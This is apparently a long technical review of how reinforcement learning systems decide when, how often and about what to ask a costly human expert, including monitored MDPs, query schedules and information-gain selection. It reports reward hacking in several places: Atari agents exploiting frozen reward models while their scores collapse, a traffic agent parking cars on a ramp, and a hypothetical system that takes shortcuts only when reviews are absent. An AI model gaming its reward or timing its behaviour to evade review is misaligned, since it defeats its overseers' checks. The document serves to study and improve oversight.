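*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with an agent in a corridor, which has a small coin nearby at the left end and a large one far away at the right end. The agent can see a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which has a cost. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and walks to the nearer one. Since it hasn't pressed the button, it sees no reward and can't correct its estimate. It therefore keeps returning to the small coin and never learns that the other is better.

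### Why paying for answers raises the worst-case loss

Much of the theory concerns the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. The usual measure of performance is regret, the amount an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option and never asking the expert. Here, that loss includes the money spent on the expert's answers.

Telling apart two options whose average rewards differ by a small gap $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. If observing rewards is free, each observation of the worse option loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. If each observation costs $c$, telling the options apart costs about $c/\Delta^2$. An agent that never learns which option is better may lose $\Delta$ in every round, or $n\Delta$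 over $n$ rounds.

The worst gap is the one at which finding out costs as much as not knowing. With free rewards, $1/\Delta = n\Delta$, so $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$ and the regret is about $n^{1/2}$. With paid rewards, $c/\Delta^2 = n\Delta$, so $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$ and the regret is about

$$n\Delta = c^{1/3}\,n^{2/3}$$

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandits with costly reward observations* that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, and they present an algorithm that achieves it.

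Ignoring constant factors, the worst-case regret over 1,000 rounds is about 32 if rewards are free and 126 if each expert answer costs $c = 2$. Over a million rounds, it is about 1,000 and 12,600. At $c = 2$, the agent should buy about $(n/c)^{2/3}$ answers over $n$ rounds, which is 63 answers (6 percent of rounds) for 1,000 rounds and 6,300 (0.6 percent) for a million. If each answer cost eight times as much, the agent should buy a quarter as many, and its worst-case regret would double.

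Most problems are easier than this. When one option is clearly better, a few answers are enough to show it. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to the gap between the best option and the others, so its number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of problem always used its entire query budget, even when fewer queries would have been enough.

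Krueger and colleagues argue that in a bandit the best strategy is to ask the expert for a while and then stop for good. If an answer isn't worth $c$ now, skipping it leaves the agent with the same information and one less round to use it, so the answer can't be worth $c$ in the next round either. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove a version of this result for experts who charge different amounts for different options. In their setting, an agent loses nothing by asking all its questions first and then committing to a single option.

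These results hold only if the options and their average rewards stay the same. A policy that keeps improving on a surrogate reward breaks this condition, because it starts producing outcomes that didn't exist when the expert last judged it. Pan and colleagues' traffic agent began parking cars on the ramp only once its network was large enough, and an expert consulted only before then would have missed it.

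### The mind-changing cost rule

An agent can in principle calculate the best time to stop asking the expert. With $K$ options, yes-or-no rewards and $n$ rounds, the number of possible beliefs it must consider grows as $n^{2K}$. For two options and 1,000 rounds, that is already about a trillion.

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut, the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many answers in a row it would need before another option could overtake its current favourite. It then compares the price of the whole batch with what it stands to lose by committing to the favourite now. The estimated number of answers is

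$$\hat m = \max\Big\{1,\ \Big\lceil 2\min_i \big((T_i+1)\,\hat\Delta_i\big)^2 \Big\rceil\Big\}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of queries the agent has made about option $i$ and $\hat\Delta_i$ is how far that option's estimated reward lies below the favourite's. The agent asks as long as

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected loss from committing now})$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets how eager the agent is to ask.

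Suppose each query costs $c = 2$, the agent has made nine queries about each of two options, and the estimated gap is 0.2. The favourite's lead in successes is then roughly $(9+1) \times 0.2 = 2$. Chance swings in a running count grow with the square root of the number of answers, so the number of answers needed to overturn this lead is proportional to $2^2$. The formula gives $2 \times 4 = 8$ answers, which would cost 16. Suppose also that committing to the favourite loses an average of 0.03 per round, because it may be the wrong option. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 30, so the agent should ask. With 400 rounds left, the expected loss is 12, so the agent should stop. The break-even point is about 533 rounds.

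The more evidence the agent has, the more answers it needs to change its mind. If the gap were still 0.2 after 19 queries about each option, overturning it would take 32 answers and cost 64. The expected loss would also be smaller, because the agent would have better grounds for its choice.

The rule avoids the mistake of one-step estimates because it estimates the value of a whole batch of answers. But it's crude because it assumes the batch would remove the entire expected loss. The answers may well leave the agent just as unsure, so $\alpha$ has to correct for this overestimate.

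Krueger and colleagues tested the method on bandits with 10,000 rounds. In one test, with six options and a query cost of $c = 2$, it did slightly better on average than a fixed stopping time and was much less sensitive to how its parameter was set. Across query costs of 2 and 50, it never quite beat the best competing method, but it performed more consistently than the others. Two of the competing methods ignored the query cost and sometimes did much worse as a result.

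### Planning questions with tree search

An agent can also plan its questions by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. Asking then becomes an ordinary action that costs $c$ and leads to a state in which the agent knows more. There are too many possible beliefs to examine them all, so Schulze and Evans sample them.

They started from BAMCP, an existing algorithm that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real action, the algorithm samples a possible world from the agent's beliefs and simulates one future in it, in which the agent may or may not ask questions. It repeats this thousands of times to build a tree of actions and answers, running more simulations on branches that have produced better results. When a simulation goes past the edge of the tree, a simpler policy chooses the remaining actions. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the method converges on the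 best policy for the agent's initial beliefs.

In practice BAMCP asked the expert far too rarely, because of what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. The simpler policy learned only from real answers. Until the agent had some, this policy acted more or less at random and made no use of what a simulated question had revealed. Questions therefore looked useless, so the agent didn't ask any real ones.

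The paper's own version, BAMCP++, lets the simpler policy learn from simulated answers during a run and use them for the rest of that run. It also averages several runs before deciding which branches to explore, so one unlucky run is less likely to rule out asking a question.

The first test was a bandit with two options, which succeeded 20 and 80 percent of the time, and each query deducted 0.5 from the total reward. With more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ earned close to what a perfect player would have earned minus the deduction for three queries, while BAMCP did little better than chance. With 15 rounds, BAMCP++ still wrongly rated not querying as the better choice after 100,000 simulations. In so short a run, querying increases the total reward only if the agent then plays almost perfectly, which happens in few of the simulated futures.

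Schulze and Evans then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods on larger problems: a version of the mind-changing cost rule, and First-N, in which the agent asks about each action in each state the first $N$ times it tries it. The table gives average returns, all with a query cost of 0.5. On the Fork tasks, the highest possible reward is 1 per episode.

| Task | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
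|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ performed best on the random environments without asking more questions, so it probably chose them better. First-N overtook it on the longer Fork tasks. A longer run gives the agent more time to benefit from questions asked indiscriminately, but it also makes the search tree much larger. Fifty episodes of Early Fork require the agent to look up to 250 steps ahead, with no more simulations than in shorter runs.

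The choice of tasks gave First-N some help, because all the rewards were yes-or-no outcomes with similar amounts of noise, so one value of $N$ suited them all. If some outcomes were far noisier than others, a fixed quota would request too many answers about some and too few about others. Still, a fixed quota takes almost no computation. In their *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations Supplementary Material*, Tucker and colleagues note that BAMCP++ needs much more computation than their own bandit algorithms, and that its published bandit tests stop at 40 steps. Careful planning seems to help most when there is little time for the benefit of an answer to make up for the query cost.

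### When nobody can see the outcome

In active reinforcement learning, an agent always gets an answer if it accepts a penalty for asking. But real experts aren't always available, and there are outcomes that no expert can observe. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for such cases. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of an agent's environment, with a monitor that determines whether the agent sees the reward.

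The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards. If the monitor is a human supervisor, the state might be whether they are in the room, the action might be to call them over, and the reward might be a negative number for their time. At each step the agent sees either the true task reward or a blank. It tries to maximise the sum of the task and monitor rewards, including task rewards it can't see, because the task doesn't change when the supervisor leaves.

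If some rewards are never visible, no amount of exploration can identify the best policy. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent with three paths. One leads to a snake and one to gold bars. The third leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. When Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes, they proposed that the agent should assume the worst about any reward it can never see. The best policy under that assumption, called minimax-optimal, is to take the gold, even if the chest is really there. A clinic that followed this principle would avoid a treatment whose results nobody could assess, and might give up its best treatment as a result.

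Pessimism hinders learning, because an agent that assigns worst-case values to everything unseen will avoid the places it needs to visit to learn the true values. The first algorithm designed for this goal, by Kazemipour and colleagues, therefore alternates between two types of episode. In observing episodes, the agent looks for rewards it has never seen, and gives a place lower priority the more often it has tried there without success. In optimising episodes, it follows the policy that looks best when missing rewards are given worst-case values. In their experiments, the number of observing episodes grew only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

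They prove that, with high probability, this method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, that number is at most proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new element is $\rho$, the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a supervisor notices only one outcome in 20, the bound is 20 times as large as with a supervisor who notices everything. Kazemipour and colleagues show, in the simpler case of a bandit, that essentially no method can avoid this dependence on $1/\rho$.

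The algorithm beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 small benchmarks and did about as well on the other five. In a separate test, monitoring carried a penalty of 0.2 per step and revealed the reward only 5 percent of the time, but the agent learned to reach the goal and to avoid the cells whose rewards it could never see. The older method kept visiting those cells because it started with random guesses about rewards and could never correct its guesses for them.

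When Kazemipour and colleagues told the agent in advance how the monitor worked, the agent needed on average 30 percent fewer steps to find the minimax-optimal policy. This suggests that telling a system when its human expert is available and what the expert can judge would be an easy way to improve it.

### Guessing at unseen rewards

This algorithm counts visits to each state, so it works only when there are few enough states to list. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks instead, in a simulated room with more than $10^{21}$ possible states. A robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses points for overwatering or spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward, but loses 0.2 points per step for doing so.

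A robot that learned a reward model from the expert's answers soon stopped asking, and did almost as well as the best possible policy. A second robot treated every reward it didn't see as zero, so it valued watering a plant only when someone was watching, and it never stopped asking. A third ignored the steps on which it saw no reward, and kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

The reward model also let the robot act well where nobody could observe it. In one experiment, only the left half of the room had monitoring, so by the theory above, no method could guarantee correct behaviour in the right half. But the robot correctly watered plants in both halves, because the plants on the right looked much like those on the left.

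Mohammedalamen and Bowling then placed cacti in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for every watering. The robot watered them about as often as the plants. It had never observed a reward for watering a cactus, and its reward model generalized from the rewards for watering plants.

To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same observations, each from a different random starting point. The models predicted similar rewards for familiar plants but often different ones for new plants. The researchers then optimised the policy against the most pessimistic few of ten sampled models. In a room with unfamiliar kinds of plants, the ordinary robot watered one kind about four times per episode, while the cautious versions cut this to about a fifth. The cautious versions also watered the familiar plants more often than the ordinary robot did.

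### Delays, tired experts and free surrogates

Krueger and colleagues assume that answers arrive immediately and concern only what the agent has just done. They acknowledge that keeping a person on call has a cost, and that instant answers are impossible for a system that acts much faster than a person. Delay also lowers the value of an answer. If the perfect answer in the clinic example arrived only after 200 of the 1,000 patients had received the old treatment, it would be worth 48 recoveries instead of 60.

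A fixed penalty per question also ignores how earlier questions affect the person answering. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a health app that encourages people to be active and can survey them about their commitment. Frequent surveys burden users and may make them less engaged with the app later. In the paper's model, a question carries no immediate penalty but can worsen the user's future state. Experts who answer too many questions may similarly become careless or stop replying, so later questions can do more harm than earlier ones.

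Gao and colleagues also explain why some systems can never stop asking the expert. An agent that only needs to learn average rewards will eventually estimate them accurately enough to stop. But if the expert can see something that keeps changing and that the agent can't observe, such as how exhausted the troops are, the expert's old answers go out of date.

The largest omission from these models is the surrogate reward. In active reinforcement learning, an agent that doesn't ask sees no reward, and the algorithms for monitored processes treat any visible reward as true. Most real systems have a surrogate that is available at every step without asking the expert, but is sometimes wrong. The value of an expert's answer then depends on how wrong the surrogate is, which may be unknown.

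The earlier search through 1,000 plans shows how this can mislead an agent. Ten expert judgements improved the chosen plan by 0.7 when the surrogate's errors were normally distributed, and by about 1.5 when they were heavy-tailed. If ten judgements cost 1.0 in the same units, asking is worthwhile only in the heavy-tailed case. An agent that wrongly believed the errors were normal would decide not to ask, and would choose a plan worth about 0. To guard against this, its designers could set aside a few queries for testing the surrogate, even when the agent calculates that they aren't worth their cost.

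## When during learning should the expert be asked?

An expert who can answer 100 questions about a system could answer them all before training starts or spread them throughout training. The timing matters because a policy produces different outcomes as it learns, and the expert can't judge behaviour that nobody has yet seen or imagined.

Suppose training lasts 10,000 runs. At run 6,000 the agent discovers a shortcut that raises the surrogate reward but ruins the real outcome, and it takes the shortcut in every later run. The expert would recognise the problem from any one of these runs. The table compares four ways of scheduling the 100 queries. In the declining schedule, the query rate halves by run 1,000 and falls to an eleventh of its initial value by the end.

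| Schedule | Queries before run 6,000 | Queries after | Wait until the expert sees the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | 100 | 0 | never |
| Fixed intervals | 60 | 40 | at most 100 runs |
| Declining rate | 81 | 19 | about 170 runs |
| When surrogate progress stalls | varies | varies | until the surrogate stops rising |

### Asking everything before training

Asking the expert every question before learning starts is convenient, because the expert can finish in one session. It is also a good strategy in a bandit, where the options never change. But it assumes that the surrogate's faults already show in the behaviour available at the start, so it misses any fault that only a trained policy would exploit.

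Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017. They trained agents on simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons between clips and on Atari games with about 5,500, all from a simulated expert. In the standard version, the comparisons arrived throughout training. Agents that got them all at the beginning performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably gave the reward model many examples of losing points but few of winning them.

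The trouble in this experiment may come more from having only a beginner agent's behaviour to judge than from asking early. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), eight people rated clips of two simulated robots before training began. With 100 ratings per person for each robot, new agents learned almost as well as they did from simulated ratings. But the clips came from the training history of an earlier agent that had already progressed from bad behaviour to good, and a project with a new task has no such history to show its expert.

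Another option is to ask the expert about hypothetical behaviour. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a program generates trajectories and a user judges them, which exposed reward hacking before the agent was deployed. This is probably the best case for asking early, since the user can judge dangerous behaviour, such as a vehicle crash, without it happening. The method requires a model of the environment that can generate realistic behaviour, including the shortcuts a trained agent would find. The user must also be able to judge the trajectories, which the paper notes may be impossible for long sequences of drug treatments.

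### Freezing the reward model

A year after the Pong result, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test of whether agents can learn without further questions to the expert, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, with 6,800 comparisons spread over 50 million steps. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Unlike the reward models in the Pong test, these had learned from comparisons collected throughout an agent's training.

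The new agents did about as well as the originals in six games but much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With continuing feedback, the agents had averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plot the frozen-model scores without listing them, but in all three games their curves show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapsed. The agent stuck at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge came from this test.

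The new agents had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues explain that when feedback continues, people can mark such behaviour as bad once it becomes common in the agent's play. They found persistent reward hacking only when agents trained without new feedback. Even with new feedback, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if the feedback contained mistakes.

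Stopping partway through training carries a similar risk. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used human preferences to repair faulty surrogate rewards, then trained new policies on them. In most cases performance held up even with longer training, but in a glucose-monitoring task it deteriorated when they trained the policy for many more steps than they had used during the repair. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair, which in effect treats the expert's approval as valid only for that much training.

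### Fixed intervals

Reviewing at a fixed interval, such as once every 100 runs, ensures that the expert regularly sees the current policy. This relies on the policy changing at a fairly steady pace, so that the surrogate can't go badly wrong between reviews. This is the condition $v\delta < \rho$ from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, with $\delta$ as the interval. The schedule misses damage that begins and ends between two reviews. Sudden drops in true reward, like those Pan and colleagues found, also make the interval hard to choose, because past reviews give little idea of how short it should be.

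Even "continuous" human feedback usually comes at intervals. When Ibarz and colleagues had real people label clips instead of a simulated expert, the people did so about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps between sessions. The whole of training had about 42 sessions. They estimated that people could make 750 comparisons an hour, so all 6,800 would take about nine hours of work, spread over ten days.

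A longer interval between labelling sessions can look better than it is. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) varied how long HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, trained between sessions while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The robot ran better with longer gaps, but a new robot trained on the resulting reward model, now frozen, ran worse.

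McKinney and colleagues suggest that with long gaps, most of the clips showed a robot that already ran well, so the reward model had little evidence about the transition from bad running to good, which a system starting from scratch has to make. They didn't see the effect in a much simpler environment, so it may not be general, but it is a reason to keep the early gaps short if the reward model will later be used to train other systems.

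Refitting a reward model to old answers can also keep it up to date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this periodically, giving more weight to answers about outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved language models without any new labels. Refitting can't do much, however, about a shortcut that appears in none of the old answers.

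### A declining rate

Christiano and colleagues used a compromise that they called label annealing. For the robotics tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy. For Atari they collected 500 this way, and then requested further comparisons at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T + 5\times10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of training so far. The rate halves after 5 million frames. The robotics formula has 2 million in place of 5 million, so the rate falls sooner.

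The schedule of questions in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was meant to produce a good reward model from the start, because an agent that trains on a bad one may pick up habits that it never loses. It was also meant to provide enough later answers to adapt the model as the agent reached new states. The Atari experiments trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that a large stock of old ones couldn't outweigh the new. Real contractors worked at uneven rates, so they followed the schedule only approximately. One contractor's deviation from it made a hopping robot's progress irregular.

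Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula but counted the agent's steps instead of frames. Of their 6,800 comparisons, about 2,300 fell in the first tenth of training and about 250 in the last tenth. This schedule makes sense if the surrogate is least reliable early on and later policies differ less and less from those the expert has already judged. It handles late failures poorly because the expert is rarely asked by then.

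Asking the expert less often as training goes on has not clearly worked better than asking at an even rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared even, declining and increasing schedules with the same total number of queries on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The declining schedule began with twice as many queries per session as the even one, and the increasing schedule with half as many. Neither gave a large gain in most tasks, and overall both were less effective than the even schedule.

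Kharyal and colleagues built a declining schedule into their own rating method. The schedule and a new way of choosing clips together brought small but consistent improvements, though in two of three tasks the method did about as well with neither. When they added the schedule to four older methods, the results stayed the same or got worse.

In all these comparisons, which used simulated experts, a declining query rate seldom sped up ordinary learning by much. None of the tasks was designed to contain a shortcut that appears late in learning, so the results don't show how much protection is lost by asking less often at the end.

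### Asking when progress stalls

The three schedules so far ignore how training is going. An event trigger instead saves the queries for moments when something seems to need attention. SPARQ, which Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) present in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, asks when the agent's progress stalls or reverses. Let $\Delta J_t$ be the recent change in a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal. The agent asks if

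$$\Delta J_t < -\epsilon \quad \text{or there has been no improvement for } P \text{ steps}$$

as long as it has queries left and enough time has passed since the last one. The threshold $\epsilon$ keeps small setbacks from triggering a query. The patience $P$ sets how long a plateau must last, and Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest one to two times the length of a typical episode. The compulsory gap between queries, or cooldown, stops the agent from asking about the same problem repeatedly.

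The SPARQ experiments used one task, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a cube on a table and grasps it. The baselines were an agent that never asked the expert, one that asked at random with a fixed probability, and one that asked at every step. All trained for 50,000 steps.

| Agent | Success rate | Share of query budget used | Queries per success | Return minus query costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
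| Never asks | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Asks at random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always asks | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ performed as well as the agent that always asked, using half as many queries. An agent that asked at random also did as well, with slightly fewer queries than SPARQ and a slightly higher return after costs. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than the random agent. They attribute the random agent's strong result to the task being easy, with questions at many different moments helping about equally.

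The table supports that explanation. The agent that always asked needed 1.33 queries per success, which implies that a typical episode lasted only one or two steps. Good timing could make little difference in episodes that short. Even this agent used barely a quarter of the budget, so no agent had to ration its questions.

When the agent asked for help, SPARQ's simulated expert supplied the correct action, which the arm carried out, instead of judging an outcome. This helps an agent that is stuck, but it doesn't test whether the trigger finds the moments when an expert should judge outcomes. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H also still list a study with several random seeds as future work.

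### Healthy progress during reward hacking

A progress trigger works only if trouble shows up as a lack of progress. If the surrogate measures the progress, reward hacking looks like success. In the frozen-model runs of Ibarz and colleagues, the predicted reward went up as the game score collapsed. A trigger based on the predicted reward would not have called the expert during the collapse.

For the recommender system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true value began to fall after week 4, but the surrogate kept rising until just after week 6. A trigger that waits for two weeks without improvement in the surrogate would therefore not call the expert until after week 8, when the true value would already have been at its lowest for two weeks.

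The objection is right about the most damaging period, but a stall trigger will usually fire eventually, because most policies stop improving, whether they are good or bad. The expert would then see the boat circling in its lagoon, so queries after convergence are valuable. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest removing them in deployment, with a rule that stops all queries once the success rate has stayed high for a while. That is sensible if success means a cube in the gripper, which is easy to verify. If success means a high surrogate reward, the rule would stop queries that could still reveal the hack.

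A trigger could depend on something other than the surrogate. Pan and colleagues compared the current policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best. Their detectors measured how differently the two would act in the same situations, on the theory that a large difference may signal reward hacking. They tested three detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 policies. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

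Two detectors based on average difference scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck, but only 53 and 55 percent on the highway ramp where larger networks parked the car. A third, based on the range of differences, scored 71 percent on the ramp and 57 percent on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task. A policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better, so this trigger would send some improvements to the expert for review.

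Uncertainty is another possible trigger. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) asks for a comparison when a variance-style measure of the agent's uncertainty is high enough, and gives theoretical guarantees for this rule. If uncertainty is measured by disagreement among several reward models, this trigger might have caught the robot that watered cacti, but it would miss a mistake that all the models share.

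### Queries at random times

Every trigger misses problems that leave its signal looking normal. Asking at random times avoids this, because the chance of asking doesn't depend on any signal. Suppose each run has a 1 percent chance of going to the expert. If the agent takes a shortcut in every run, the expert will first see it after 100 runs on average. The chance that the expert sees none of the first 300 runs is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent, however good the surrogate reward looks.

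Rare failures take longer to find. If the shortcut appears in only one run in ten, reaching the same 5 percent takes about 3,000 runs. Random queries are therefore good for finding a policy's habitual behavior but likely to miss an occasional disaster.

Asking at fixed intervals is also independent of the surrogate, and it detects a permanent shortcut slightly sooner. Asking at random times prevents the system's behavior from synchronizing with the schedule. For example, a logistics system that an expert reviews every Monday might take shortcuts only at weekends, when traffic is light, and the reviews would never reveal them.

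Random queries also provide a fair estimate of how often the system fails. If the expert rejects 5 of 20 randomly chosen runs, the estimated failure rate over that period is 25 percent, give or take 10 points. The same result from triggered queries would be a much less reliable estimate, because the trigger selects unusual runs.

A project can get this protection and still keep its trigger. In the example of 10,000 runs, it could let the trigger choose 80 queries and place the other 20 at random. The expert would then see the shortcut after about 500 runs on average, and the chance of missing it in all 4,000 remaining runs would be about 1 in 3,000. This would leave 20 fewer questions for the moments when the agent seems to need help. On SPARQ's task, that would have made almost no difference, because random questions worked as well as triggered ones. It might matter more on a harder task.

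Seeing the shortcut once doesn't correct it, because a single answer hardly changes a reward model fitted to thousands of others. Even targeted retraining can fail. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining a language model's reward model on the bad behaviours already discovered did not prevent reward hacking. An expert's rejection should at least prompt more questions about similar runs before the next scheduled review. It is a better trigger than stalled progress because it comes from someone who has looked at the outcome.

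## Which outcomes should the expert be shown, and how should the question be put?

A system may produce thousands of trajectories before it asks the expert, who may have time to judge only one or two. Choosing these at random helps to estimate how often the system fails, but often adds little to the reward model, because most trajectories resemble ones the expert has already judged. Selection rules are meant to pick questions whose answers would add more.

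### Disagreement and information gain

Many rules rely on an ensemble, a group of reward models like the one that made the plant-watering robot more cautious. Where the models disagree, the expert's past answers don't show which are right, and a new answer will be evidence against some of the models.

Disagreement among models is different from each model being unsure. Suppose four models predict how a commander will compare two convoy runs. If the runs are almost identical, each model may give a 50 percent chance that the commander prefers the first. The answer is unpredictable, but it would teach the system nothing, because all four models gave both answers the same probability. For another pair, two models might give 90 percent and two 10 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but either answer would be strong evidence against two of the models.

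Expected information gain measures this difference. For an ensemble of $m$ equally plausible models, it is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to one of the answers and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The near-identical runs have an information gain of $1 - 1 = 0$, and the other pair has a gain of $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

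An ensemble of four reward models only crudely samples the reward functions that fit the expert's answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents another way to sample plausible neural networks, so that a system can estimate information gain for large reward models.

### Expert ratings of robot grasps

*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) describes an early test on a real robot. An arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal, sensing only the forces at its fingertips. An expert rated some of the grasps on a scale from −1,000 to 1,000, and a reward model learned to predict the ratings from the forces.

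The reward model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a rating for each outcome and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty grows with distance from the outcomes the expert has already rated. After every 15 attempts, the algorithm picked the grasp most likely to beat the best one so far. The expert was asked to rate it only if the model's uncertainty about that grasp was well above the usual noise in the expert's ratings. In those cases, the robot repeated the grasp for the expert to see.

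In three trials of 150 attempts each, the robot asked for 6, 12 and 27 ratings, and it learned a good grasp every time. In the trial with 27 ratings, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts, and the robot could no longer make the grasp it had learned. Its new attempts produced unfamiliar forces, so it asked for many more ratings until it had found another grasp.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple surrogate reward that aimed for a certain total force. A robot trained on it usually picked up the box but didn't keep it in its original orientation, which is hard to express as a formula about forces. The learned reward also carried over to a new object, a wooden pestle, which the robot learned to grasp using only the ratings from the first trial.

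The researchers rated the outcomes themselves, and there were only three trials. Still, a few well-chosen ratings guided 150 attempts, and the robot's uncertainty showed that more ratings were needed for the broken thumb.

### When the most uncertain question is useless

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer could change a decision. Suppose a planning system must send a convoy at night by either a coast road or a mountain road. The mountain road is worth 8 points. The coast road is worth 10, but only 5 if the commander objects to it passing through villages. The system assigns a 20 percent probability to this objection. It also assigns a 50 percent probability to the commander disliking night driving, which would lower the value of both routes equally.

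If the system asks nothing, it should choose the coast road, which has an expected value of $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$, leaving aside night driving. It has time for one question, which the commander will answer truthfully.

| Question | Information gain | Improvement in the choice of route |
|---|---|---|
| Do you object to driving at night? | 1 bit | 0 points |
| Do you object to driving through villages? | 0.72 bits | 0.6 points |

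Information gain selects the question about night driving, because the system is most uncertain about it. But the system will choose the coast road whatever the answer. The answer to the question about villages has a 20 percent chance of making it switch roads, and switching would gain 3 points.

Simulations also show that a much better estimate of the reward can lead to only a slightly better policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) used ten simulated users to test a method for asking highly informative questions. In two navigation tasks, the error in the learned reward was 84 and 97 percent lower than with the best competing method. Policy accuracy was only 5 and 1 percentage points higher, perhaps because the competing methods already produced good enough policies.

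A similar problem may explain why asking about uncertain actions sometimes works no better than asking at random. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches using four simulated trainers that were right between 30 and 90 percent of the time. The agents still received the ordinary reward from their environment. In a taxi game with many routes to success, the two approaches scored almost the same, 209.8 and 209.2. On a frozen lake where every successful route had to pass through several particular points, asking about uncertain actions scored 26.4 and asking at random scored 19.1. Asking about uncertain actions also kept three virtual diabetes patients in the healthy glucose range more of the time than asking at random did, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

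Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many actions are acceptable, an agent may be very unsure which is best even though the choice hardly matters. In a more constrained task, uncertainty is more often a sign that a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Choosing questions for their effect on the policy

One solution is to ask only if the answer would change what the system learns to do. Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, proposed a rule called expected policy divergence. For each outcome $o$ that the expert could rate, the robot calculates

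$$\text{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\text{KL}(\pi^*_{o,R} \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

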